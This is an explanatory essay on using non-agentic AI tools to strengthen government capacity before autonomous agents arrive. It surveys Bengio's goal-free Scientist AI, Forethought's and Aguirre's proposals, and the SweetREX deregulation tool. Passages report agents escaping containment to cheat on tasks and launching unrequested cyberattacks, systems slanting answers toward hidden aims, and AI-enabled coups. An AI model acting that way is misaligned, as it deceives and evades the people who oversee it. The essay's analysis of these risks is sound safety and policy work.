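# Using non-agentic AI to build governance capacity before autonomous agents arrive

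## What non-agentic AI is, and what governance capacity means

Non-agentic AI, often called tool AI, answers, predicts or analyses when a person asks and leaves every action to that person. A chatbot that summarises a bill for a legislator is one example. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. For example, an agent might book the legislator's travel, pay for it and rearrange the diary when a flight changes.

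Some researchers want governments to use tool AI to get better at governing AI before autonomous agents become powerful. Public bodies often lack the staff to read, count and check as much as their duties require, and AI can take on much of that work. An AI that only reports its findings is also less dangerous than one that acts on them. The proposal depends on a clear distinction between tools and agents, and on a clear account of what governments lack.

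### One task, two systems

Suppose a ministry wants to withdraw regulations that no law requires it to keep. Some regulations carry out a statutory duty. Others reflect the ministry's own past choices, and it may withdraw them if it follows the proper procedure.

A non-agentic system takes the statute and the regulations and lists the sections of the regulations that the statute does not seem to require, with the relevant passage beside each. It then stops, and a lawyer reads the list, strikes out the mistakes and decides whether to do anything further.

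An agent receives a single instruction to remove the rules that the statute does not require. It searches the rulebook, compares each section with the statute, drafts a repeal notice with a legal justification, logs in to the government's publication system and files the notice. If the system rejects the file, the agent corrects the format and tries again. Both systems could use the same language model, but a wrong entry on the list wastes some of the lawyer's time, while a wrong repeal is already in the official record by the time somebody notices it.

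Many arrangements lie between these two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five ways of carrying out a single request for an account of generative AI's economic impact in the United States. The model, its software and its working environment stay the same, and only the user's role changes, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer.

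Their scheme also applies to the repeal. As an operator, the lawyer runs the search and occasionally asks the system for a summary. As a collaborator, the lawyer splits the rulebook with the system and edits a shared draft. As a consultant, the lawyer answers the system's questions while it plans and does the work. As an approver, the lawyer hears from the system only when it gets stuck or is about to file. As an observer, the lawyer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues call even the operator version an agent, though software that acts only when asked and leaves the planning to its user is a tool in the ordinary sense.

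Tools and agents differ by degree, depending on how many steps a system takes and who approves them. Developers choose how autonomous a system is, and they can keep a very capable model under close supervision or let a weak one run alone on a simple job.

A system's access matters as well. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, distinguishes a system's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things its software and permissions allow it to do. The simplest distinction within an action-space is between reading and writing. For example, a repeal system that can read the rulebook but has no login for the publication system cannot file anything, however long it works unattended.

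Approval is the weakest of these safeguards. Officials often describe their safeguard as a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews or approves an AI system's output before it takes effect. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers who lose interest will rubber-stamp requests, and they point out that an agent that needs only a simple click to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs no click. To detect this problem, IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers overrule the system and how long they take to respond.

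An official can hand over a decision even to a tool that takes no action, for example by copying a model's list of regulations into a repeal notice without opening the regulations themselves.

### Is the model itself a tool?

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues define agency by properties of the AI itself, rather than only by how people set it up. The three properties, each a matter of degree, are affordances (the system's scope to act on the world), goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another), and intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose a risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would prevent most such cases.

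Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. A chess program has it, because it chooses moves that help it win. A language model that has only learned to predict human text does not, in their account. But companies then train the model further to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly, which typically gives it goals of a kind. By that standard, the chat models officials use today are not strictly non-agentic, and they count as tools because of how officials use them. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposes building an AI without goals from the start, a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate how probable statements are.

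Even such a system could become part of an agent. A short program can ask a question-answering model what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, feed back the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues list this among the ways their own design could go wrong. A contractor or a later administration could therefore turn a non-agentic tool that a government has bought into an agent with modest effort.

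There is also no standard definition of "agent" to hold vendors to, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and choice of software. Lassiter and Bent prefer to grade systems on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. The label is therefore a poor guide for anyone reading a government press release, who needs to find out what the system can change and who has to agree first.

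### The four parts of governance capacity

Governance capacity is the ability of public bodies to learn what is happening, decide on a response, carry it out and check compliance. It differs from legal power. In *Capacity in regulation*, Lodge and Mennicken (2017) observe that regulators with similar legal powers perform quite differently, and attribute much of the difference to money, skills, staff numbers and access to information.

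They sort regulatory capacity into four types that match the four parts fairly well. Analytical capacity is the ability to diagnose and forecast developments. Coordination capacity brings scattered stakeholders into decision-making. Delivery capacity organises the regulatory process, and oversight capacity covers monitoring and enforcement. Coordination matches "deciding" less closely than the other types match their parts, since an official can decide alone.

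Even a cheap policy draws on all four kinds of capacity. Lodge and Kai Wegrich argued this earlier in *Advancing governance innovation*, published in risk&regulation, using the example of the friendly letters that tax offices send to remind people that most others pay early. Somebody has to understand the social norm and why a reminder works, somebody has to print and send the letters, several ministries have to cooperate, and a regulator has to make sure nobody bullies the recipients.

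AI governance shows that governments can have some parts of governance capacity without others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies 144 bodies with some role in the rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Only nine of them are dedicated AI regulators. Several governments built the ability to evaluate models without giving the evaluators authority to act on the results. Only six of the twenty jurisdictions name a monitor independent of the regulated party, and none of those monitors is an AI institute. In places like these, a better analytical tool would improve the reports, but the people receiving them still could not act on them.

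So it matters which part of governance capacity each use of tool AI would strengthen. The table shows this for six uses. Compute, in the first row, means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models.

| Use of non-agentic AI | What a person gets from it | Part of governance capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking compute | Estimates of where chips and data centres are | Learning what is happening, and some checking |
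| Forecasting | Probabilities of future events | Learning what is happening |
| Analysing public consultations | The main themes in a large pile of responses | Deciding |
| Supporting public deliberation | A picture of where participants agree and differ | Deciding |
| Reviewing regulations | Lists of rules to keep, change or drop | Carrying out |
| Verifying international agreements | A finding on whether a party kept its promise | Checking compliance |

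Some of these placements are debatable. Consultation analysis could go under learning, since a ministry learns from it what people think, but I put it under deciding because ministries consult when they are about to decide something. Reviewing regulations could also go under deciding, but I put it under carrying out because most of the work is maintaining an existing rulebook.

Carrying out decisions is also where tool AI can help least, because by definition it leaves every action to a person. It can prepare the paperwork for a repeal, but officials must still sign, publish, defend and enforce it. If a ministry mainly lacks people to do those things, listing repeals faster will add to their backlog and make it more tempting to let the software file the notices.

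Lodge and Mennicken name other obstacles, unrelated to software: political and legal uncertainty, unreliable funding, and organisations that ignore one another. They doubt that strong regulatory capacity can develop where companies can undo a decision by appealing to politicians or dragging it through the courts.

Another difficulty is that AI systems change over time. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) lists abilities that governing institutions need, including the ability to update their own capacity as these systems change, because a framework designed for older systems governs newer ones in name only.

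### The pre-agent period

The pre-agent period is the time when AI is useful for analysis but powerful autonomous agents do not yet exist or are deliberately held back. Such a period can occur on its own if AI that analyzes well turns out to be easier to build than AI that acts reliably, and governments that act quickly can use the interval. Policy can also create one by restricting autonomous systems while leaving tools free to improve. Proposals of this kind would stop short of smarter-than-human autonomous AI and put the effort into trustworthy tools instead.

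As of December 2026, AI agents are in wide use. The interval that simply occurs is therefore mostly in the past.

In a global survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. These are employees' accounts of their own employers, so they are a better guide to the direction of change than to the exact level of adoption. In May, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which described agentic systems as increasingly present in mission-critical environments.

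Governments are among the users of AI agents. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. In one example, an agent in a government department sorts incoming letters and works out which legal provisions apply to a query. None of the organisations gave its agents unrestricted autonomy, and many set checkpoints where a person must approve the next stage. The sample is too small to represent every organisation, but it shows that public offices are using agents under supervision they chose.

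Those checkpoints restrict only a ministry's own use of AI. They limit its mistakes but don't give it more time to prepare, because the companies it regulates keep building and deploying agents at their own pace. A policy would have to bind those companies to create the pre-agent period that the proposals have in mind.

### Announcement, pilot, trial, adoption

Tool AI is still useful now that agents have arrived, but it was proposed as a way to prepare for them, and it served that purpose only if governments actually used it. Claims that a government "is using AI" can refer to very different situations, which the repeal example can distinguish.

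An announcement is a ministry's public statement that it has, or will have, a system for reviewing its regulations. It is evidence of intention. In a pilot, a few officials use the system on a limited batch of rules to see whether it fits their work. In a trial, lawyers also review the same regulations independently, and someone measures how often their list differs from the system's and checks which was right. Adoption means that the ministry's lawyers use the system routinely, outside any evaluation, and that decisions about which regulations to repeal depend partly on what it finds.

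The steps do not always come in that order. A ministry can adopt a tool that nobody has tested properly, and in that case heavy use is not evidence of its accuracy. It can also run an excellent trial and then stop using the tool when project funding ends.

Survey figures also blur the steps. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns against confusing adoption with maturity. It also cites survey data showing that nearly half of respondents on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, use AI agents or plan to. That figure combines current users with people who only plan to use agents.

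## Proposals to build protective AI tools first

The main proposals for using AI to prepare for more dangerous AI date from February and March 2025, when agents were only beginning to spread. All recommend some form of differential AI development, which means advancing AI uses that reduce risk faster than uses that create it. They disagree about whether to build protective tools sooner, delay dangerous systems, or, as Yoshua Bengio's group proposes, design AI so that it never acquires goals.

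### Bringing the tools forward

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for building protective AI tools quickly in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle very rapid AI progress, published the paper. "Existential" refers to risks that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.

They sort the useful tools into three groups. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, help people see what is coming and work out what to believe. Coordination tools help parties reach and keep agreements that would benefit all of them. For example, an AI system might search for a deal between rival laboratories, or inspect a site under a treaty without leaking the site's secrets. Risk-targeted tools each deal with one danger. For example, software can screen orders for synthetic DNA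 to stop people from using commercial suppliers to build a pandemic virus.

The groups follow the steps of dealing with any new danger, which are noticing it, agreeing on a response and carrying out that response. They therefore cover most of governance capacity, and treaty inspection also covers compliance checks.

Companies will build many protective AI tools without encouragement. Forethought accepts that nobody could bring an important application forward by decades, and that extra effort might speed up a profitable or fashionable one by only weeks or months. Extra effort could bring an application forward by many months or even years if few customers will pay for it.

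Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose four ways to get that gain, and DNA screening can illustrate each. The first is data and task evaluation. AI improves fastest where there are good examples and a reliable way to grade answers, so a funder could pay for a set of DNA orders that experts have labelled harmless or dangerous. The second is scaffolding, the software around a model that feeds it documents, breaks up its task and checks its output. A screening model might need a connection to databases of known viruses. The next generation of models may make that software unnecessary, but a few months' advantage can still justify building it when timing matters.

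The third way is to influence who gets compute. As AI does more of the research, progress on a problem depends increasingly on how many chips it gets, so persuading a laboratory or a government to reserve chips for screening would speed up that work. The fourth is to remove barriers that have nothing to do with AI. DNA suppliers may refuse good screening software because it is awkward to use, because they do not trust its maker or because customers want their orders kept secret.

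A single team can start building protective AI tools without permission. Slowing a technology down usually requires agreement among everyone able to build it, since one developer who carries on can undo the effort. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the companion piece to the proposal, also describes speeding up protective tools as more cooperative than slowing other technologies down. Hardly anyone objects to better forecasting, while trying to delay a technology antagonizes the people building it.

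The appendices also give reasons to expect modest results. Investors may move their money elsewhere once a charity funds an application, so the total effort barely changes. Later AI may easily reproduce work that took a lot of effort to do by hand. A whole approach can become obsolete, as earlier translation software did when deep learning arrived. Forethought therefore recommends projects that bring benefits soon, and good datasets over software written for one model.

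In 2025 Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on such tools immediately. In February 2026 Forethought followed up with *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series of designs for particular products. One would answer a typed question with a probability as accurate as an expert forecaster's. Another would keep a public record of how often a given person's claims on a topic had turned out to be right. Forethought hopes other people will build them.

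### The order of arrival

Forethought argues that even a short speed-up matters if it makes a remedy arrive before the danger it addresses instead of after. Hypothetical numbers can illustrate when this happens.

Suppose that 24 months from now AI models become able to guide an amateur through the design of a dangerous virus, but screening software that would catch the amateur's DNA order is not ready until month 27. For the first three months of the danger, the software would not be available. If a funder sped up its development by four months, it would be ready in month 23, one month before the danger.

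That works only if the suppliers use the software on the day it is ready. Suppose adoption takes another year, because a ministry has to write a rule requiring screening and the suppliers have to buy, install and test the software. The unprotected period then lasts from the month the danger arrives until a year after the software is ready.

| Case | Danger arrives | Tool ready | Tool in use | Months unprotected |
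|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up, immediate use | 24 | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| Four-month speed-up, immediate use | 24 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| No speed-up, a year of adoption | 24 | 27 | 39 | 15 |
| Four-month speed-up, a year of adoption | 24 | 23 | 35 | 11 |
| Four-month speed-up, eight of the twelve adoption months completed in advance | 24 | 23 | 27 | 3 |

If adoption takes a year, the speed-up still shortens the period of danger by four months, but the remedy arrives nearly a year late. Technical work alone would have to be sped up by fifteen months to close the gap. Writing the rule and preparing the suppliers before the software exists saves eight months in this example, twice as much as the faster software does. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt put barriers to use last among their four ways of speeding things up. For tools that need a government to act, those barriers probably cause most of the delay.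 How quickly governments adopt such tools is an empirical question.

The example is simplified. Dangerous capabilities tend to emerge gradually, and a screening tool may catch most orders but miss some. Having the protective tool first matters most when a single disaster would cause irreversible harm, as a pandemic would. If the harm is small and reparable, such as a wave of convincing scam messages, a tool that arrives late still provides most of its benefit.

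### Holding the danger back

The other date in the example can also change. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that governments should prevent the arrival of AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and at least as capable as the best humans. He calls this closing the "Gates".

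An AI system lies beyond the Gates only if it combines all three properties. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is extremely capable but narrow. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do nothing else. A small language model is general, but neither autonomous nor very capable. Aguirre calls all AI that stops short of the Gates "Tool AI". His use of the term is broader than one limited to AI that leaves every action to a person, since it includes the auction bot, which acts by itself. He does not claim that all Tool AI is safe, and compares it to a chainsaw and AI beyond the Gates to a pet tiger.

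He proposes four measures to keep the Gates closed:

- Developers would measure and report the compute they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would set hard caps on that compute, which the law and security features in the chips would enforce.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they pay for harm even if nobody proves them careless. Developers of weaker or more controllable systems would be exempt.
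- The most capable systems would need strong evidence of safety before anyone built them, and lesser systems would face lighter rules.

Aguirre considers this practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

Tool AI would then help to repair the institutions that have to manage AI. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay Keep The Future Human, describes systems that trace a claim back through the analysis to the raw data, so that people can see the basis for it. Other systems would work out why countries are stuck on problems like antibiotic resistance, where acting first would put a country at a disadvantage, and look for a solution. Officials could also "talk to a city" by questioning a system that has taken in the views of millions of residents. The chapter argues that current AI can already do much of this work, but that the market is unlikely to provide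 it.

He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether people can manage such powerful tools. The tools could still help someone make a chemical weapon, and they could displace a great many workers and manipulate people for profit. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to modify, users can usually remove its safeguards, so he would restrict what developers may publish.

If closing the Gates delayed the danger in the example by eighteen months, to month 42, the software that comes into use in month 35 would be seven months early, even after a full year of adoption. A delay that long makes up for slow government, which a four-month speed-up cannot do. But it requires agreement among governments and companies that have strong reasons to keep going, while Forethought's proposal requires no delay. Closing the Gates has also become harder. Aguirre observed in March 2025 that autonomy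 lagged behind the other two properties, but companies have since put autonomous agents into wide use. The barrier now depends mainly on limiting how general and how capable those agents become.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which the organisation describes as work in progress, offers a compromise. Several researchers have suggested a single international project with control over all the most compute-intensive AI development. The note proposes restricting only large training runs aimed at the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research. Governments would subsidise helpful abilities, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements. They could award prizes, or promise in advance to buy a system that reaches a certain standard. Enforcement looks feasible because so few companies can afford such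 large training runs that inspectors could watch each company closely. Aguirre's caps apply to compute whatever its purpose, so they are simpler to check, but they would also stop a very large model intended only for forecasting.

### Choosing the moment to pause

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes that governments and companies will delay AI development only for a limited time, and asks when a delay would do the most good. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is strong enough to radically improve society's defences but, given the precautions people have taken, cannot disempower humanity. By defences he means methods for building AI safely, the ability to measure a system's risk, and the ability to hold back when necessary.

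The timing of a pause matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI enters the sweet spot in month 20 and, without a pause, leaves it in month 26. A six-month pause that begins before month 20 gives people time to think, but their AI is too weak to help much, and they still get only six months in the sweet spot afterwards. The same pause in month 25 doubles that to twelve months. If the pause begins after month 26, people must work with systems that could already take control.

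Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter. A country or company that has practised small pauses may find a large one easier, so early restraint could increase the capacity for later restraint instead of using it up. He also recognises that a plan to advance quickly towards danger and stop at the last moment gives people reason to doubt that anyone will stop.

He does not require the helpful AI to be non-agentic, but one of his examples of a system that cannot seize power is an AI that lacks the capacities an agent needs. Tool AI could therefore stay in the sweet spot at a level of ability that would make an agent dangerous. He also suggests the sweet spot may come earlier for some tasks than others, since AI may be able to help governments coordinate before it can do research on AI safety. That is encouraging for governance tools, most of which need a system that can read, count and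 compare.

There may be no sweet spot if any AI strong enough to transform our defences is also strong enough to defeat them. AI may also pass through the sweet spot too quickly for it to be useful, and it may be hard to tell when the world is in it. A commenter on the essay added that each developer has its own frontier and that everyone's safety depends on all of them. One careful company gains little by pausing in the sweet spot if a competitor does not pause. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed the problem of several actors in an earlier essay and left it out of this one for simplicity. Governments can hardly leave it out, because they have to regulate all the developers at once.

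### Building AI without goals

Bengio and his colleagues propose changing the AI itself by building a goal-free "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes three uses for it: helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and supporting research on how to build even more capable AI safely. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

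In July 2026 LawZero released its safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unintended goals to ordinary training, which teaches a model to imitate people and then to please them. The paper proposes two changes.

The first change is in the training data. Suppose a company announces that its new model passed a safety test. An ordinary model learns to produce sentences like the announcement. The Scientist AI's training data would record that the company made this claim on this date. Whether the model passed becomes a separate hypothesis, and the system has to estimate its probability from all the evidence, including the company's reasons to exaggerate. Direct measurements and mathematical proofs are recorded as facts, and almost everything else is recorded as claims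 that someone made.

The second change is that training never rewards the system for what happens after people act on its answers. A prediction that a bank will fail, for example, could frighten depositors and so cause the failure. Rewarding the system for that accurate forecast would teach it to bring about its own predictions. Bengio and colleagues allow the outcome into a later dataset as a recorded event, but never use it to score the system that made the forecast. They call this property consequence invariance.

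Before passing on an answer, separate software uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm. If the increase exceeds a set limit, the software withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the named harm by more than a set amount despite this check. The bound is a product of two numbers:

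chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, where all possible predictors are grouped by how far their answers depart, in total, from those of an ideal reasoner with the same data. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at first and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance is at most one in a million.

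The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 people, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each person, for a total of 10,000 errors. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all of them occurring would be 1 in 10^20,000.

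They present that figure as an illustration. The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and in real neural networks they often are not. A predictor with a single bias, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. Whether such biases are as rare as the argument requires is an empirical question.

The argument for a small C is that training does not reward harmful consequences, so it does not push towards dangerous predictors, though it could still favour them by accident. The case also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the system's starting assumptions, and that the ideal reasoner would itself be safe behind the check over a whole deployment. The last assumption matters because many small permitted risks can add up to a large one.

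Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Nobody can directly calculate C or R. Testers could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors with similar total error, but failing to find them would not prove it. The step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The guarantee is relative to the ideal reasoner, so even an honest system can miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

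Forethought calls this kind of work differential paradigm development, which means helping a safer way of building AI win out over others. Its appendices list reasons for doubt, including the cost of competing with the wealthy companies that usually set the dominant approach. LawZero's $40 million is a small sum for that purpose, but it is more plausible as the budget for a checking system, which would only have to work alongside other companies' agents. Demand for such a system has grown. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post by Bengio, discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

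### The risk of speeding up AI in general

Because protective AI is still AI, some work on it may hasten the danger. In the screening example, suppose the work that gets the software ready four months sooner also brings the dangerous capability forward by one month. Both then arrive in month 23. If the capability comes forward by two months, the world is unprotected for a month even if the software is used as soon as it is ready. Everyone working on other defences also has two fewer months to prepare.

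Forethought replies that the size of this effect depends on the tool. A negotiation assistant contributes little to the core of AI progress. It might speed progress up by attracting investment to the field and slow it down by drawing talented people away from more general research, but either effect is likely to be tiny. Aguirre's argument about a different question supports the point about investment. He doubted that even a government crash programme would do much to hasten human-level AI, because investment was already close to its limit.

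The reply is weak for tools that do research. Carlsmith regards automated research on AI safety as the most important application, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include it among their risk-targeted tools. Yet Forethought's note on international projects identifies automated AI research as the most worrying capability. A system that can design and run experiments on making AI safe can probably also run experiments on making it more powerful. Carlsmith worries about this too, and that companies will use "AI for safety" as cover for dangerous work. For such tools, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having them sooner against the value of the lost time, and accepts that people who fear faster progress more will draw the line elsewhere.

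Tools that governments would use to review regulations or read consultation responses are on the safe side of that line, because they are applications of existing models and improving them does not make the next model more powerful.

### Misuse by small groups

Tools that help people coordinate can be used for good or harmful purposes. Software that finds a treaty acceptable to five governments could also help five companies fix their prices. Forethought itself warns that some of these tools could help a small clique gain and keep power over everyone else. With tools for making binding commitments, a group could make its threats believable and extort others. Societies could also use these commitment tools to bind themselves to choices they do not yet understand.

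According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), leaders have always needed other people to seize power, but sufficiently advanced AI could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. This gives a small group seeking power a particular reason to want AI. Most of the danger comes from AI that acts, such as military robots, but AI that only analyses information contributes too. A government could use a system that summarises citizens' opinions to respond to them or to identify its opponents.

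There are two replies, and neither removes the problem. The first is that some tools do good even when a rival has them. Forethought's note on international projects gives the example of AI that finds mutually beneficial agreements, which the United States would want a competitor to have as well. The same is partly true of forecasting. Two governments with accurate forecasts are less likely to blunder into a conflict, but a good forecast also helps a government that is planning an attack.

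The other reply is to control who can use the tool and whom it serves. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre proposes public and nonprofit AI developers, and AI assistants legally required to put their users' interests first, as lawyers are. Wide access reduces the advantage of a clique, but it also gives the tool to more people who might misuse it. The safest arrangement therefore depends on the tool. It may be public access for a forecasting service, but for a system that inspects military sites, it is access for very few people, with outsiders able to verify the system's reports.

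The objection is strongest for tools that a government uses on its own people. If a ministry gains governance capacity from them while courts, journalists and opposition parties gain none, the ministry becomes harder to hold to account. Speeding up the development of tools for those who oversee the ministry would reduce this risk. Forethought's design series includes a tool that would let citizens check their institutions without exposing sensitive information.

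### Staying non-agentic, and keeping up

All proposals that rely on AI tools need those tools not to become autonomous agents, which proponents acknowledge is hard to ensure. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests deliberately limiting models' ability to plan, or training them to avoid questions about what to do. The Forethought note raises the same concern about permitted models, which outsiders could retrain into prohibited ones.

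A commenter on the forum LessWrong went further and questioned the distinction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* between a chess program, which has a goal, and a classifier, which does not. A classifier trained only to rate chess moves by quality becomes a chess player, without any change to the model, as soon as somebody treats its top-rated move as the one to make.

The point is correct about how people use a system, but it does less to weaken Bengio's main concern, which is a system that slants its answers to serve hidden aims. A move-rating classifier has no aim that would lead it to misrate a move, so a government could rely on its answers until somebody turned it into an agent.

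*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions whether even the system's answers are safe. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an agent to do it. The Scientist AI's filter could catch this, but its designers would have to include the creation of dangerous agents among the harms it checks for and judge correctly which agents are dangerous.

The same critic predicts that Bengio's team will always trail laboratories that let their AI explore, because seeking out information is the best way to do science. The critic also claims that no system can learn causes from data alone, since two things that occur together may share a hidden cause. This second claim is too strong, because a system can learn about causes by reading the results of a randomised trial that somebody else performed, and Bengio and colleagues would include medical studies and replicated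 experiments in the training data. The system could also recommend experiments for people to run. This is slower than an agent running its own experiments overnight, so the prediction that Bengio's team will trail at the frontier is reasonable.

How much this matters depends on the proposal. It matters a lot for Aguirre's Gates, since any company that built agents anyway would gain an advantage, so he relies on law and chip controls instead of persuasion. For a ministry that wants a summary of 50,000 consultation responses, a model somewhat behind the frontier is probably good enough. LawZero's checking system falls in between, because it has to understand a stronger agent's plans well enough to recognise the dangerous ones.

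Good tools may also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people might have hoped for an early period in which goal-seeking agents planned poorly and did little damage. If excellent forecasting and planning tools already exist, the first agent that can query them skips that period. Governments could limit this effect by keeping the strongest planning tools away from autonomous systems, but they would have to do so despite commercial pressure to connect the two. LawZero faces this pressure too, and its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agentic extensions of its predictor as the direction of its current research.

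## AI review of federal regulations in the United States: SweetREX

In 2025 a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group in the Trump administration, built an AI tool called SweetREX to help the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) repeal regulations. Like a non-agentic system assisting a ministry's lawyer, SweetREX lists rules that no statute requires. It then drafts the paperwork for repealing them. The tool is named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year undergraduate. According to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, Sweet told officials from several agencies on a call in August 2025 that it ran mainly on Google's Gemini models. The White House budget office hosted the call and planned to extend the tool to other agencies.

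Most of the public evidence comes from slides, instructions and spreadsheets that HUD released to Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, under the Freedom of Information Act. Much of it is sales material. One spreadsheet compares the tool with unnamed "other AI" on thirteen features, and marks yes for the tool and no for the others on every feature. The documents are good evidence of how DOGE wanted HUD to use the tool, but not of how well it worked.

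### One rule's path through the tool

Congress passes statutes, and agencies write regulations to carry them out. Each regulation cites the statutes that authorise it. SweetREX takes a regulation section by section, fetches the cited statutes from the official online US Code, and has a language model judge whether they require the section. The yes-or-no answer goes into a spreadsheet with an explanation. In the reviewer guide for HUD staff, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, the answer column is called "Statutorily Required".

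If a regulation fails to cite a relevant statute, the model is not given that statute and may wrongly answer no. Virginia ran a similar project, and the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management says in its *End of Administration Report* (2026) that citations in the state's regulations are often incomplete. The office considers the alternative, searching all state and federal law, very slow and prone to false positives.

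The guide's worked example is a section on penalties from the Agriculture Department's sugar programme, which limits how much sugar each processor may sell. Under paragraph (a), a processor that knowingly sells more than its allocation must pay a fine of three times the market value of the sugar. Paragraph (b) lets the government claim damages from a processor that ended up with a surplus allocation because it supplied wrong information. Paragraph (c) fines growers who knowingly harvest too much, and is the only one of the three that opens by citing its statute. In the example, the section stays, but brackets mark (a) and (b) for deletion.

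A reviewer in the programme office can accept these deletions by leaving the next columns blank. To save paragraph (a), the reviewer enters its number in one column and a justification in another. The reviewer also recommends a legal route. An ordinary repeal begins with a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites public comment before anything changes. The guide reserves direct final rules, which skip that stage, for changes unlikely to attract serious objections. It reserves interim final rules, which take effect on publication and collect comments afterwards, for urgent cases. A policy lead and a lawyer then sign off on the row.

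The guide's sugar example ends here, but DOGE's slides describe the later stages. The legal team uploads the spreadsheet, and the software returns a marked-up copy of the regulation with drafts of a notice and a direct final rule. Lawyers edit these and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. Once the comment period closes, the software groups comments that make the same argument. If sugar growers and confectioners each sent thousands of similar letters, the lawyers might see just two arguments. (The British government has tested how accurately AI does this kind of grouping.) The team selects the arguments that belong in the final rule, and within minutes the software emails them a draft to edit and submit.

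SweetREX is non-agentic because it waits for a person at each stage and files nothing itself. But it writes the first draft of every document in the file, and according to one slide, staff "make all the decisions" and should "focus on editing".

### Deletion as the default

The guide instructs reviewers to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". To keep a section that the tool would delete, a reviewer must write three or four sentences, ideally explaining why the section is essential to the agency's core mission, its statutory duties or the integrity of a programme. Deleting a section that the tool would keep requires about one sentence. Reviewers who agree with a deletion have almost nothing more to do, while those who disagree must then look for parts of the section to cut.

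Suppose the tool marks 200 of an office's sections for deletion and the staff think 100 of them are worth keeping. The staff would have to write 300 to 400 sentences of argument to keep those 100, but none to accept all 200 deletions, so a tired or hurried reviewer will tend to accept the deletions.

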